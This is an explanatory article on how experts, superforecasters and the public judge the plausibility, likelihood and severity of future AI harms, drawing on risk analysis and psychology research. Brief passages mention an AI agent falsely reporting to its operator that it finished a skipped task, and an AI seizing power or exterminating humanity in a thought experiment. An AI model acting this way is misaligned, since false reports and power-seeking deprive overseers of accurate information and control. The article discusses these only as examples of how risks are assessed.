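# How experts and the public judge the plausibility and seriousness of future AI harms

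## What likelihood, plausibility and severity mean

Assessing future AI harms means judging in advance what damage artificial intelligence might do and how much that damage would matter. Governments, companies, academic researchers and professional forecasters do this with surveys, forecasting tournaments and scenarios. A scenario is a description of future events written to be examined, not a prediction. Nearly all of this work depends on judging whether a harm could happen and how bad it would be. People easily confuse these two judgements, and they also confuse whether a harm could happen with how likely it is.

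Take a clerk in the finance department of a mid-sized company. She joins a video call with the chief financial officer, who works abroad. The face and the voice are right. He explains that the company is about to close a confidential acquisition and that the money has to go out today, so she makes the transfers. In fact the officer was never on the call: criminals had used AI to build a moving, talking copy of him from old recordings. (Something very like this has already happened to a real company.)

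Before the events in this story, someone could have asked four questions about them. Could this happen at all? How likely is it by a given date, such as the end of next year? How bad would it be? How much should the company spend on preventing it? A person can consistently answer "yes" to the first, "one chance in a thousand" to the second and "it would ruin us" to the third. The fourth answer depends on the other three, and on what the available precautions cost and how well they work.

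Risk analysts have a standard way to separate such questions. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Analysts have had more trouble agreeing on what the words mean. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a textbook chapter, quotes Kaplan's account of a committee that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. The Society for Risk Analysis (2020) has since issued a glossary, but anyone comparing two surveys still has to check how each one uses its terms.

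Likelihood is the probability that a defined event happens by a stated date. Changing either the event or the date can change the probability a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fooled by a fabricated call in a given year. Across 10,000 such companies, if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one is fooled that year is about 63%. Similarly, a 2% chance each year comes to about 18% over ten years. Two people who seem to disagree sharply about "the likelihood of deepfake fraud" may have different events or deadlines in mind.

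Official usage is often looser than this. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, ties the probability of harm to the expected duration of the hazard, but lets assessors express it either as a number between 0 and 1 or in words such as "high" and "low". For an event with no track record, even the number is a degree of belief, because there is no frequency to measure. Such subjective probabilities are accepted in risk analysis, and a 2010 US Department of Homeland Security lexicon, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon, lists them among the most common uses of probability in the field.

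Severity is how bad the harm would be if the event happened. Whoever judges it has to suppose that the event has occurred and then assess the damage, partly to avoid counting likelihood twice. Suppose a harm would cost $1 billion and has a 2% chance of happening. An assessor who finds it far-fetched, and so marks its severity down to $20 million, has already counted the low likelihood once. If a colleague then multiplies that figure by 2%, the expected cost comes out as $400,000 instead of the correct $20 million. The extreme form of this mistake is to dismiss a scenario as implausible without assessing its severity at all.

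Severity also needs a unit. The clerk's company can measure it in money, while Aven (2010), in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, mentions the number of fatalities. Some researchers split severity further. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had 234 people read short stories about harms from generative AI in the media. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories, which were set in the United States in 2029. The readers rated severity, plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups on separate scales. Separate scales help, but people may still let one judgement influence another.

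### Plausibility and probability

Plausibility is a non-numerical judgement of whether a scenario could reasonably happen, given what is known. The clerk's story is plausible to someone who knows that software can imitate a face during a live call and that companies sometimes transfer money on an executive's word. Someone who believes that live imitations still flicker and break up will find it implausible.

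That is a workable definition, but scholars of foresight (the study of methods for thinking about possible futures) don't all accept it. In *Understanding “plausibility”*, Urueña López (2019) observed that the field treats plausibility as a necessary but not sufficient test of a good scenario, yet has no consensus on what it means or how to apply it. He distinguished its use as a methodological limit, which excludes some scenarios, from its use as an aid to anticipation, which lets people think about futures they would otherwise have ignored. He considers plausibility more flexible than probability because it includes the probable and extends beyond it.

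*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) treats a scenario as plausible when there is enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". This leaves open how much evidence is enough, and people will differ over whether a given scenario has it. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) traces such differences to the assumptions each group brings, how it connects them, and what it infers from them. A payments auditor and a video engineer could read the clerk's story with equal care and disagree about its plausibility, because the auditor is thinking about approval rules and the engineer about image quality.

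Risk analysts tend to be less happy with a purely qualitative notion of plausibility. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, reviewed how the literature uses the word and concluded that it mixes a judgement of likelihood with a judgement of the knowledge behind it. They recommend stating the likelihood as an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single figure, along with a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is. For example, "plausible" might become "between 5% and 30%, on weak evidence".

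In *What Does It Mean to be «Plausible»?*, Dahlman found twelve meanings of "plausible" in statements about legal evidence. He argued that probability can express all of them, which other evidence scholars had denied. He considered the ambiguity harmful because courts that apply a vague standard of proof may treat like cases differently. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, thought the choice between plausibility and probability had become unproductive, and they tentatively proposed combining the two in various ways.

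I think the main question is what we would lose by replacing the word "plausible" with a number. If Dahlman's argument carries over from the courtroom, we would lose nothing. For Glette-Iversen and her co-authors, a bare number would leave out how good the evidence is. For Urueña López the loss would be larger, since some futures worth discussing have no probability that anyone could defend. Glette-Iversen's position has a practical advantage for AI harms because it takes the quality of the evidence into account. Two people may both call the clerk's story plausible for very different reasons, one because she has studied many similar frauds and the other because he knows nothing that rules it out.

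*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary people make the distinction at all. Its 264 participants were recruited online, and all had a degree or an equivalent qualification. They studied diagrams of causes and saw the current figures for monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price, then gave a high and a low future value for each. The instructions varied by only one word, asking for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

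If people think more broadly about what is plausible than about what is probable, the "plausible" group should have given wider ranges. For COVID-19 deaths, the difference was not statistically significant. For house prices, the "plausible" range was only modestly wider. The average gap between high and low house price estimates was roughly £83,000 to £100,000 under "plausible", depending on how complicated the diagram was, and £66,000 to £85,000 under "probable". The gap was much larger under "surprising", at £174,000 to £213,000.

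In a follow-up questionnaire, however, those in the "plausible" group did associate the word with a coherent causal story and with nothing preventing the outcome, and they distinguished this from being likely. So people may know the difference between the words and still give similar numbers. The experiment was a short online task about pandemics and house prices, its participants weren't specialists, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. Still, it is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks how "plausible" an AI harm is, because the answers probably reflect in good part how likely people think the harm is.

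Plausibility matters mainly in the first column of Kaplan and Garrick's table, where it determines which scenarios are listed. A scenario that nobody lists is given no likelihood or severity, so it counts for zero in any later sum. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to add a catch-all row for scenarios nobody had thought of. But Derbyshire and colleagues, who discuss this remedy, point out that admitting unknown possibilities exist doesn't stop them from coming as a surprise.

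### Expected harm and what it leaves out

Once a scenario has a row, the simplest way to combine the other two columns is to multiply them:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

Suppose harm A has a 40% chance of happening in the next five years and would cost $10 million. Its expected harm is $4 million. Harm B has a 2% chance over the same period and would cost $1 billion, so its expected harm is $20 million, five times that of A, even though B probably won't happen in that time. B's likelihood would have to drop to 0.4% for the two to be equal, so someone could think the 2% estimate is several times too high and still have to rank B first.

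Spending should depend on how much expected harm a precaution removes, so B doesn't necessarily deserve five times the budget, and the money may be better spent on the smaller harm. Suppose that for $200,000 the company can make its clerks ring executives back on a known number before paying, and that this halves the likelihood of A. That removes $2 million of expected harm. Suppose also that a $5 million programme would cut the likelihood of B from 2% to 1.8%. That removes $2 million as well, but costs twenty-five times as much.

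Multiplying likelihood by severity leaves out much about a risk, including whether the harm can be reversed. A company worth $500 million can take a $10 million loss, claim on its insurance, change its procedures and carry on, but harm B would put it out of business. Averages are a sensible guide to frequent, survivable losses, because good and bad luck roughly even out over the years, but a much poorer guide to a loss that leaves no later years in which to recover. This is one reason to keep more than the average. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes, which distinguishes a rare ruin from a frequent nuisance even when their expected values match.

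A single dollar figure also leaves out who bears the loss. In the clerk's case, it might fall on the shareholders, an insurer, or the clerk herself if she loses her job. The figure adds these losses together as if they all belonged to one person. It doesn't show whether the people who would bear the loss chose to run the risk, which many would regard as the most important thing about it.

The estimates themselves are also uncertain. If informed people put the likelihood of B anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, its expected harm is between $1 million and $50 million. Harm A's $4 million falls within that range, so it is no longer clear which harm ranks higher. Aven accounts for this uncertainty by defining risk in terms of events, consequences and uncertainties, with uncertainties replacing Kaplan and Garrick's likelihood. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that a low probability based on weak knowledge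 is a bad reason to dismiss an extreme outcome. Expected harm is still a decent first way to rank harms, provided that someone then considers what it leaves out.

### Whose judgement, and of what

In studies of AI harms, an expert is a respondent whom the researchers chose for knowledge of AI or of the harm in question. The Homeland Security lexicon similarly defines a "subject matter expert" as a person with in-depth knowledge of a specific field. But AI harms usually involve at least two fields. A machine-learning researcher knows how convincing a synthetic face can get, and a bank's fraud investigator knows how often a large payment goes through on one person's approval. Each is an expert on part of the clerk's scenario. Studies also differ in whom they count as an expert, so a claim about what experts think means little unless the reader knows which experts were asked.

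A lay respondent is a member of the public whom researchers select without regard to expertise. Lay respondents can still have relevant expertise, since a large public sample will include a few programmers and fraud investigators. Some researchers don't divide respondents into experts and lay people. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, collected scenarios about generative AI and the news from technology developers, content creators and news consumers, and treated each group as having its own kind of experience.

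A superforecaster is someone selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, where people put probabilities on events and organisers later score them against what happened. That record is evidence of skill at estimating likelihood, whatever the subject. It is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead, because it comes from questions that have already resolved, and it is little evidence of skill at judging severity, which these tournaments don't test.

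AI-enabled deception means causing false beliefs through AI. A person can use an AI system to deceive someone else, as the criminals did with the clerk, or the system can deceive on its own, for instance when an AI agent tells its operator that it has finished a task it skipped. The likelihood of the first depends heavily on what criminals can get hold of and what they stand to gain. The likelihood of the second depends more on how developers train the system and how closely anyone checks its work, so a person can reasonably find one plausible and the other not.

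## How people judge whether a scenario could happen

A reader deciding whether the clerk's story could happen usually has no statistics to go on. She pictures the events, compares them with cases she has heard of and with what she knows about how such things work, looks for anything that would stop them, and then decides. In practice, people skip steps, return to earlier ones, and often reach a verdict within a second or two. It is still useful to separate the steps, because psychologists have studied them separately and each is prone to different errors.

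### Picturing the events

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic and explored it in ten studies with about 1,500 people. It works much of the time, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place. But it is much easier to recall words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

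Nobody can count instances of a harm that hasn't happened yet. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people make up stories that lead from the present to the event, and judge its likelihood by how easily they can do so. In their account, one very compelling story can have the same effect as several, and if no reasonable story comes to mind, people treat the event as impossible or nearly so. This part of their 1973 paper is openly speculative, and its example is an imaginary clinician with a depressed patient. A year later, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgement under uncertainty*, listed "the plausibility of a particular development" among the things people often assess by availability.

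There is some evidence that imagining an event can be enough to make people judge it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more inclined to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ, which suggests that the effect doesn't reach every related belief. Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, but this had no additional effect.

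Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985, found that imagining an illness could make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easily people could imagine it. Someone who struggles to imagine an event may come away thinking it less likely than before. If this carries over to AI, some harms will seem more likely than others for reasons unrelated to their odds. The clerk's story is easy to picture because it has a face, a voice and a bank transfer, but a gradual loss of trust in recorded evidence has no particular scene to imagine, so it may seem less likely even to someone who has thought about it for longer.

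People also tend to picture too few versions of events. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people mostly imagine simple stories, in which only the most obvious things change. In a conflict, this leads to what they called the fallacy of initiative. A player thinks of his own plans more readily than his opponent's, so he assumes the opponent has less imagination than he does. They gave the example of a mediocre chess player who switches sides and suddenly sees new moves. A company's security team could make the same mistake by imagining that criminals will try a fake video call, fail because of a new approval rule, and give up.

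### Known cases, causes and obstacles

People can picture things they don't believe could happen, such as a carpet flying. Much of the evidence on how people judge whether something could happen comes from experiments with children. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly two decades of this work, which began in 2007, when Shtulman and Carey asked children and adults whether various events could happen in real life. Both groups accepted ordinary events, such as eating an apple, and rejected impossible ones, such as walking through a brick wall. Adults also accepted odd but possible events, such as drinking onion juice, about as readily as ordinary ones. Most four- to six-year-olds said the odd events could not happen, and even eight-year-olds accepted them much less often than adults did. Other research groups have since found the same pattern of denial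 many times, including in China and Iran.

The children did accept some rare events as possible. Shown a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understood that a person could draw the red one without looking. Goulding and colleagues suggest this is partly because the child can see every possible outcome and doesn't have to think of any. People reading about a new AI harm rarely have the possible outcomes laid out for them in this way.

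Some psychologists doubt that children who answer "no" when asked whether an improbable event could happen mean that it's impossible. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (2025) points out that children aged six to eight report trouble imagining impossible events but not improbable ones. They may mean that improbable events don't happen, rather than that they can't.

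Adults accept that onion juice is possible, but with an unfamiliar technology they may be in a similar position to the children. Children may call an event impossible because they can't think of circumstances that would bring it about, or because they can't recall a similar event they have seen or heard of. In experiments, telling children how a juicer turns apples into apple juice didn't persuade them that someone could drink cauliflower juice. They were more accepting when the example was pickle juice, which gave them both a mechanism and an unusual precedent. But such information never persuaded all the children, and its effect doesn't show what children do when nobody prompts them.

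Precedents matter to adults too. Goulding and colleagues report that how similar adults think an event is to past ones predicts whether they think it is possible. Most people think someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few of them could name a biological reason, but they have heard of people who lived a little past 100 and of nobody who came near 200. Experience can also limit how large a loss people worry about. Tversky and Kahneman cite Kates's 1962 study of flood plain management, which found that recent floods seemed to set the largest loss that managers thought they should be concerned with.

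Adults may also judge an event by asking whether anything would *prevent* it. They tend to explain why something is impossible by citing a fact or principle that rules it out, and young children do this less. This matters for AI scenarios because ignorance leads to opposite conclusions depending on which question a person asks. If a reader who knows nothing about video imitation or payment controls asks how the fraud on the clerk would come about, he can't fill in the steps and concludes that it couldn't happen. If he asks what would stop it, he can't think of anything and concludes that it could. Because both answers come from his lack of knowledge, a survey researcher can't learn much about the fraud from either.

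### Norms and the credibility of the story

Beliefs about what people should do also affect judgments of what is possible. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that adults who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral events impossible. Given time to reflect, adults normally agree that such events can happen. According to Goulding and colleagues, hurrying had no similar effect on answers about ordinary or merely improbable events. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, later replicated the effect in a registered report, for which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that people set aside immoral and irrational options without much thought to save their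 attention for options worth considering.

That habit is a problem when people judge harms, because many harm scenarios depend on somebody behaving badly or foolishly. For example, a company releases a system it knows to be unsafe, or a clerk's colleague sells recordings of the chief financial officer. A hurried reader may think "nobody would do that" and conclude that the scenario couldn't happen. The effect fades with reflection, so it should be weaker in a workshop than in a survey where people rate forty scenarios in ten minutes. However, these experiments didn't use AI scenarios.

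The characters in a story and the person telling it also affect whether people believe it. Children are more likely to believe that a chef could drink onion juice than that a sailor could, because they can see how a chef might get some. Similarly, a fraud seems more believable when it is committed by a criminal group with money and technical staff than by a bored teenager. An implausible story can also make people trust its teller less. Goulding and colleagues give the example of a friend who says that phone masts control people's thoughts, which may lead the listener to doubt the friend's other claims. This reaction is often sensible, since a wild claim is some evidence that its source is careless. But when a specialist gives an accurate warning that sounds absurd, listeners who lack her knowledge will trust both her and the warning less.

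Ronfard and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people reflect on a first impression when they are uncertain about it. Consistent with this, both children and adults take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones. But Goulding and colleagues reasonably object that a child who lacks the relevant knowledge may feel certain that something is impossible, and so have no reason to reflect. An adult who has never heard a cloned voice could be just as certain that voice cloning is impossible.

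### Why detail makes a story convincing and less likely

One prediction for next year is that a company will lose more than $1 million to a fabricated video call. A second is that criminals will use a finance chief's conference talks to build a live copy of him, invent a confidential acquisition, and take more than $1 million from his company in a fabricated video call. The second prediction can't be more probable than the first, because every case that fits the second also fits the first. If the first has a 30% chance, and half of such frauds would follow the detailed plan, the second has a 15% chance. Many readers would still find the second more believable, because it explains how the fraud is carried out.

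Judging the longer story to be more likely is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1983. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on the use of fictional AI scenarios in security policy, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that the more events such a scenario contains, the more likely it will seem. They connect this with how well the sequence fits the reader's existing view of the world. A detail that doesn't fit can have the opposite effect. An engineer who notices a mistake about the software may stop believing any of the story, even if the fraud would work just as well with different software.

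A reader who couldn't see how the fraud would happen may reasonably raise her estimate of how likely the fraud is after reading a story that fills in the steps. But she would be mistaken to think that particular story is more likely than the fraud happening in any way.

### Many unlikely routes to the same harm

People can also make the opposite error, which is to reject a harm because they have rejected a story about it. Suppose the clerk's fraud needs five things to go right for the criminals. They must find enough recordings, build a copy that works live, get the clerk onto a call, convince her, and get the payment past the bank. Give each step a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of the whole story is then

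0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

The chance of a step can depend on whether earlier steps succeeded. Criminals who can build a good live copy probably have a better than usual chance of convincing the clerk with it. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once the step before it has succeeded, the whole story has about a 20% chance. Someone who multiplies the chances as if the steps were independent can easily get a figure that is far too low.

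Now go back to the 3% story and suppose that there are eight stories like it, all ending with the company losing the money. The criminals might clone only the voice and telephone, for instance, or forge a supplier's invoice, or take over a manager's messaging account and imitate her style. If the stories are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.03125)⁸ ≈ 22%

A reader who rejects each story in turn has a 97% chance of being right each time, but if she concludes that the harm they share won't happen, she has more than a one in five chance of being wrong. So rejecting each story doesn't justify rejecting the harm.

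People easily make this error when they round small probabilities down to zero, because the sum of all eight is then zero too. Montgomery and Nelson describe such rounding as a common failure in security planning. They cite the American aviation and law-enforcement agencies that did not act on warnings before September 2001 about aircraft being used as weapons, because they considered the plot highly unlikely.

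The 22% figure depends on the stories being independent, meaning that learning how one turned out wouldn't change the odds of the others. In practice, the stories will often share steps. For example, all eight might require a convincing live imitation, and they would all fail if nobody could make one. In the table, each story still has five steps and a 3% chance of happening, but all eight share their first few steps, and the remaining steps are independent.

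| Steps that all eight stories share | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 6% |
| All 5 | 3% |

If the stories share one step, the chance of the harm hardly changes, but if they share four, it falls most of the way to the chance of a single story. Dependence between the stories can also raise the chance of the harm slightly. If no two stories can both happen, their chances add up to 25%. Eight stories with a chance of about 3% each therefore give a total between 3% and 25%, however they are related.

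None of this shows that any particular harm is likely. Somebody has to find eight real routes, and eight versions of one story with different job titles would belong near the bottom of the table. But people may well miss routes that exist. In another of their 1973 studies, Tversky and Kahneman showed 54 people two patterns of crosses and asked how many paths led from top to bottom, taking one cross from each row. One pattern had three rows of eight and the other had nine rows of two. The median guesses were 40 and 18, but each pattern has 512 paths. Counting paths through a grid is very different from working out how a fraud could happen, and most of those paths would be trivial variations if they were crimes. Still, the study suggests that people's first impressions of how many routes exist are unreliable and tend to be too low.

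Montgomery and Nelson distinguish a story from the harm it describes when they discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips ends up exterminating humanity in a fight over resources. They consider this scenario extraordinarily implausible and complain that it draws attention away from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power or harms people.

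### What expertise changes

Expertise helps at nearly every step. A specialist can explain how a scenario would unfold where a lay reader cannot, knows of more precedents, and can identify the obstacle that would prevent it. She can therefore rule out some frightening scenarios and take some dull ones seriously.

But knowledge of obstacles goes out of date. An engineer who spent last year watching live imitations flicker has good reason to think that they flicker, and may go on thinking so after the fault is fixed. Montgomery and Nelson warn that availability can keep planners' attention on existing machine-learning systems, at the expense of newer and more disruptive uses. Yet this is hard to avoid, even in their own guidelines, where they recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future" and list machine-learning approaches that don't yet exist among the assumptions to keep out of scenarios.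 The rule does keep out fantasy, but the field produces new approaches every year, and a planner who followed the rule strictly would leave out much of what a scenario is supposed to prepare her for.

A recent experiment suggests that experts also list different risks from those listed by lay people and AI agents. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, asked 42 domain experts and 42 lay people to trace the consequences of four AI products, then the consequences of those consequences. The products ranged from companion chatbots, which people already use, to a conceptual "death app". AI agents built on language models did the same exercise. The experts listed fewer risks than the agents, and their risks were typically less systemic, meaning less likely to spread widely through society, but other domain experts rated them more probable.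 The lay participants raised more emotionally charged concerns. The study can't establish that the experts were more accurate, because the raters may have the same blind spots and nobody has yet been able to check their ratings against events.

Confident dismissals of new technology have a long record of failure. Goulding and colleagues mention people who argued against radio signals crossing oceans, flying machines and nuclear energy, and whom events proved wrong within their lifetimes. Such lists are selective, of course, since few people collect the dismissals that turned out to be right. (The same authors also mention the alchemists and the inventors of perpetual-motion machines, who wasted their time on things that really were impossible.)

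For AI there is more direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A benchmark is a standard test, and a system can do well on one without being much use to a criminal or a company. The finding also concerns only the median expert, and experts disagree. Still, it is a good reason to ask an expert who says something could not happen when she last checked the obstacle she thinks prevents it. The finding is weaker evidence that experts underestimate *harm*, because a harm also requires someone to cause it, on purpose or through carelessness, and institutions that fail to stop it. An expert on AI models may overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of either one.

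## How people judge how bad a harm would be

A reader who accepts that the clerk's story could happen still has to decide how bad it would be. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly by asking people how "risky" various technologies are. The answers reflect how often harm happens as well as how severe it is, because people may call an activity risky if it often does a little harm or if it might one day do terrible harm. But they still show which features of a harm make people take it seriously.

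### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychometric model is a method of studying risk perception by having people rate many hazards on the same scales. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two co-authors developed it in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978) as an alternative to the work of Chauncey Starr, who had tried to infer acceptable risk from economic data. They instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

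To rate perceived risk, people considered the risk of dying from each item. They gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20. They also rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
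- how far skill or care can prevent death or injury
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal, if one happens

The last scale comes closest to measuring severity, because people rate each hazard as if the mishap has already happened. But it measures only deaths, so a fraud that ruined a family would score near the bottom.

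Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together. For example, people tended to rate voluntary risks as controllable and well known. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, and found two. A hazard scores high on dread if people think of it as catastrophic, deadly and frightening. It scores high on unfamiliarity, which the researchers called "unknown risk", if people think of it as new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. A later study, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, classed nerve gas as dreaded but known, microwave ovens as unknown but not dreaded, nuclear reactors as both dreaded and unknown, and bicycles as neither.

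Dread mattered more than other factors in lay people's judgments of risk. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) therefore presents the research as a way to anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, and dropped eight for not reading the instructions. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, and the same two dimensions explained it, though dread had more influence than in 1978.

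### Do experts judge differently?

*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 follow-up, compared three lay groups with a group of experts. Two of the lay groups, the League members and students, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. The experts rated it much less risky than any lay group did, but they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did. The researchers had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' average ratings followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing.

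Risk analysts often rank hazards by expected harm, measured in deaths. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes a 1985 text on a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people, with a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. The meltdown's expected harm is 0.0005 deaths per reactor per year, or one death per 2,000 years of reactor operation. An analyst who ranks hazards this way would rank the meltdown very low, while a lay reader may be thinking about the 50,000 deaths.

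Lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well when researchers asked for them. Their risk ratings differed from their own death estimates because they also considered factors such as the potential for disaster and the threat to future generations. But they also disagreed with technical estimates. Almost 40% of the respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, while an official American reactor study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

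Later researchers challenged the contrast between experts and the public. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. One problem was that the groups differed in more than expertise. In a 2002 study of the millennium bug, 93% of the experts were men, against 63% of the lay respondents, and the experts were about twice as likely to be highly educated. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, reported that only one earlier study had checked accuracy, using a mixed group of 15 experts. In their own comparison, insurance underwriters did only modestly better than students.

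In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) argued that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge a risk to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study that fits this. Specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated nuclear hazards as low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. They presumably understood both kinds of radiation, so technical knowledge alone doesn't explain well why they rated nuclear hazards low and radon high.

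The best reply to Rowe and Wright came from a study that matched its groups. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. Both groups rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees gave electrical failures an average of 50 and bird strikes 46, while the pilots gave both about 30. The pilots' ratings also corresponded better to how often the incidents happened.

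So expertise can help when other differences are small, although the pilots were still about eleven years older on average. But the study checked judgments against frequency, so this is better evidence about likelihood than about severity. The pilots had also learned from detailed reports on past accidents, which don't exist for AI harms that haven't happened yet.

Another criticism is that the model explains little of the variation in perceived risk. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* puts the share at only about 20%, and calls the model's apparent power a statistical illusion caused by analysing averages, which hide disagreement between people. If most people find nuclear power both more dreadful and riskier than cycling, average dread and average perceived risk will correlate closely across hazards, even if dread can't explain why one person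 thinks nuclear power is riskier than her neighbour does.

Slovic and colleagues used the answers of 95 lay people to check, for each of 30 hazards, whether those who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The correlation reached 0.20, which is weak, for only 13 of the hazards. They called the results "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals and noted that careless answers and differences in how people used the scales would weaken the correlation. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) later reported that the model explained individuals' ratings better than researchers had thought.

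The model therefore predicts which hazards a group will fear better than it predicts which people will fear a given hazard. This limits its use in understanding disputes about AI, where people often disagree about a single technology.

### How liking a technology affects the judgement

The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits from their overall feeling about it. People who like a technology tend to think it safe and useful, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), which applied the psychometric model to 71 AI scenarios, describes this inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit as a consistent pattern across technologies. Actual risks and benefits often rise together, because people have little reason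 to put up with a dangerous technology unless it is useful.

In 1994, Alhakami and Slovic linked the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit to how favourably a person viewed an activity overall. Finucane and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments published in 2000. In the first, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger inverse relation than people who had more time, as one would expect if people first answer from feeling and then correct themselves on reflection. In the second, the researchers gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read only that the benefits were large often lowered their estimates of the risks.

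Efendić and colleagues repeated the information experiment with larger samples in 2021 and again found a strong inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. But unlike in the original experiment, telling people that a technology had low benefits didn't make them think it riskier. The information effect also has a less emotional explanation. People may assume that regulators would not have allowed a dangerous technology unless someone had made it safe, or that more money has been spent on the safety of a very useful one. The time-pressure result is harder to explain this way.

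The original 1978 study found little systematic relation between perceived risks and benefits. But some participants rated the risks and others rated the benefits, so no one person's feelings could influence both ratings. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which some respondents saw beneficial activities as low in risk, while others saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial.

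If the effect carries over to AI harms, the order in which people learn about a technology's benefits and harms could change how bad they think its misuse would be. People who first hear of voice cloning as a way to restore voices lost to illness may judge a cloned-voice fraud more leniently than those who first hear of it from a neighbour who was robbed, even though the fraud would do the same damage.

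### When the number of victims makes no difference

Risk analysts have often assumed that a harm is worse when it has more victims. Some have modelled the social cost of an accident as N^α, where N is the number of deaths and the analyst chooses α. If α is 1, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If α is 1.2, the single accident counts about two and a half times as much as the 100 separate ones, because 100^1.2 is about 251.

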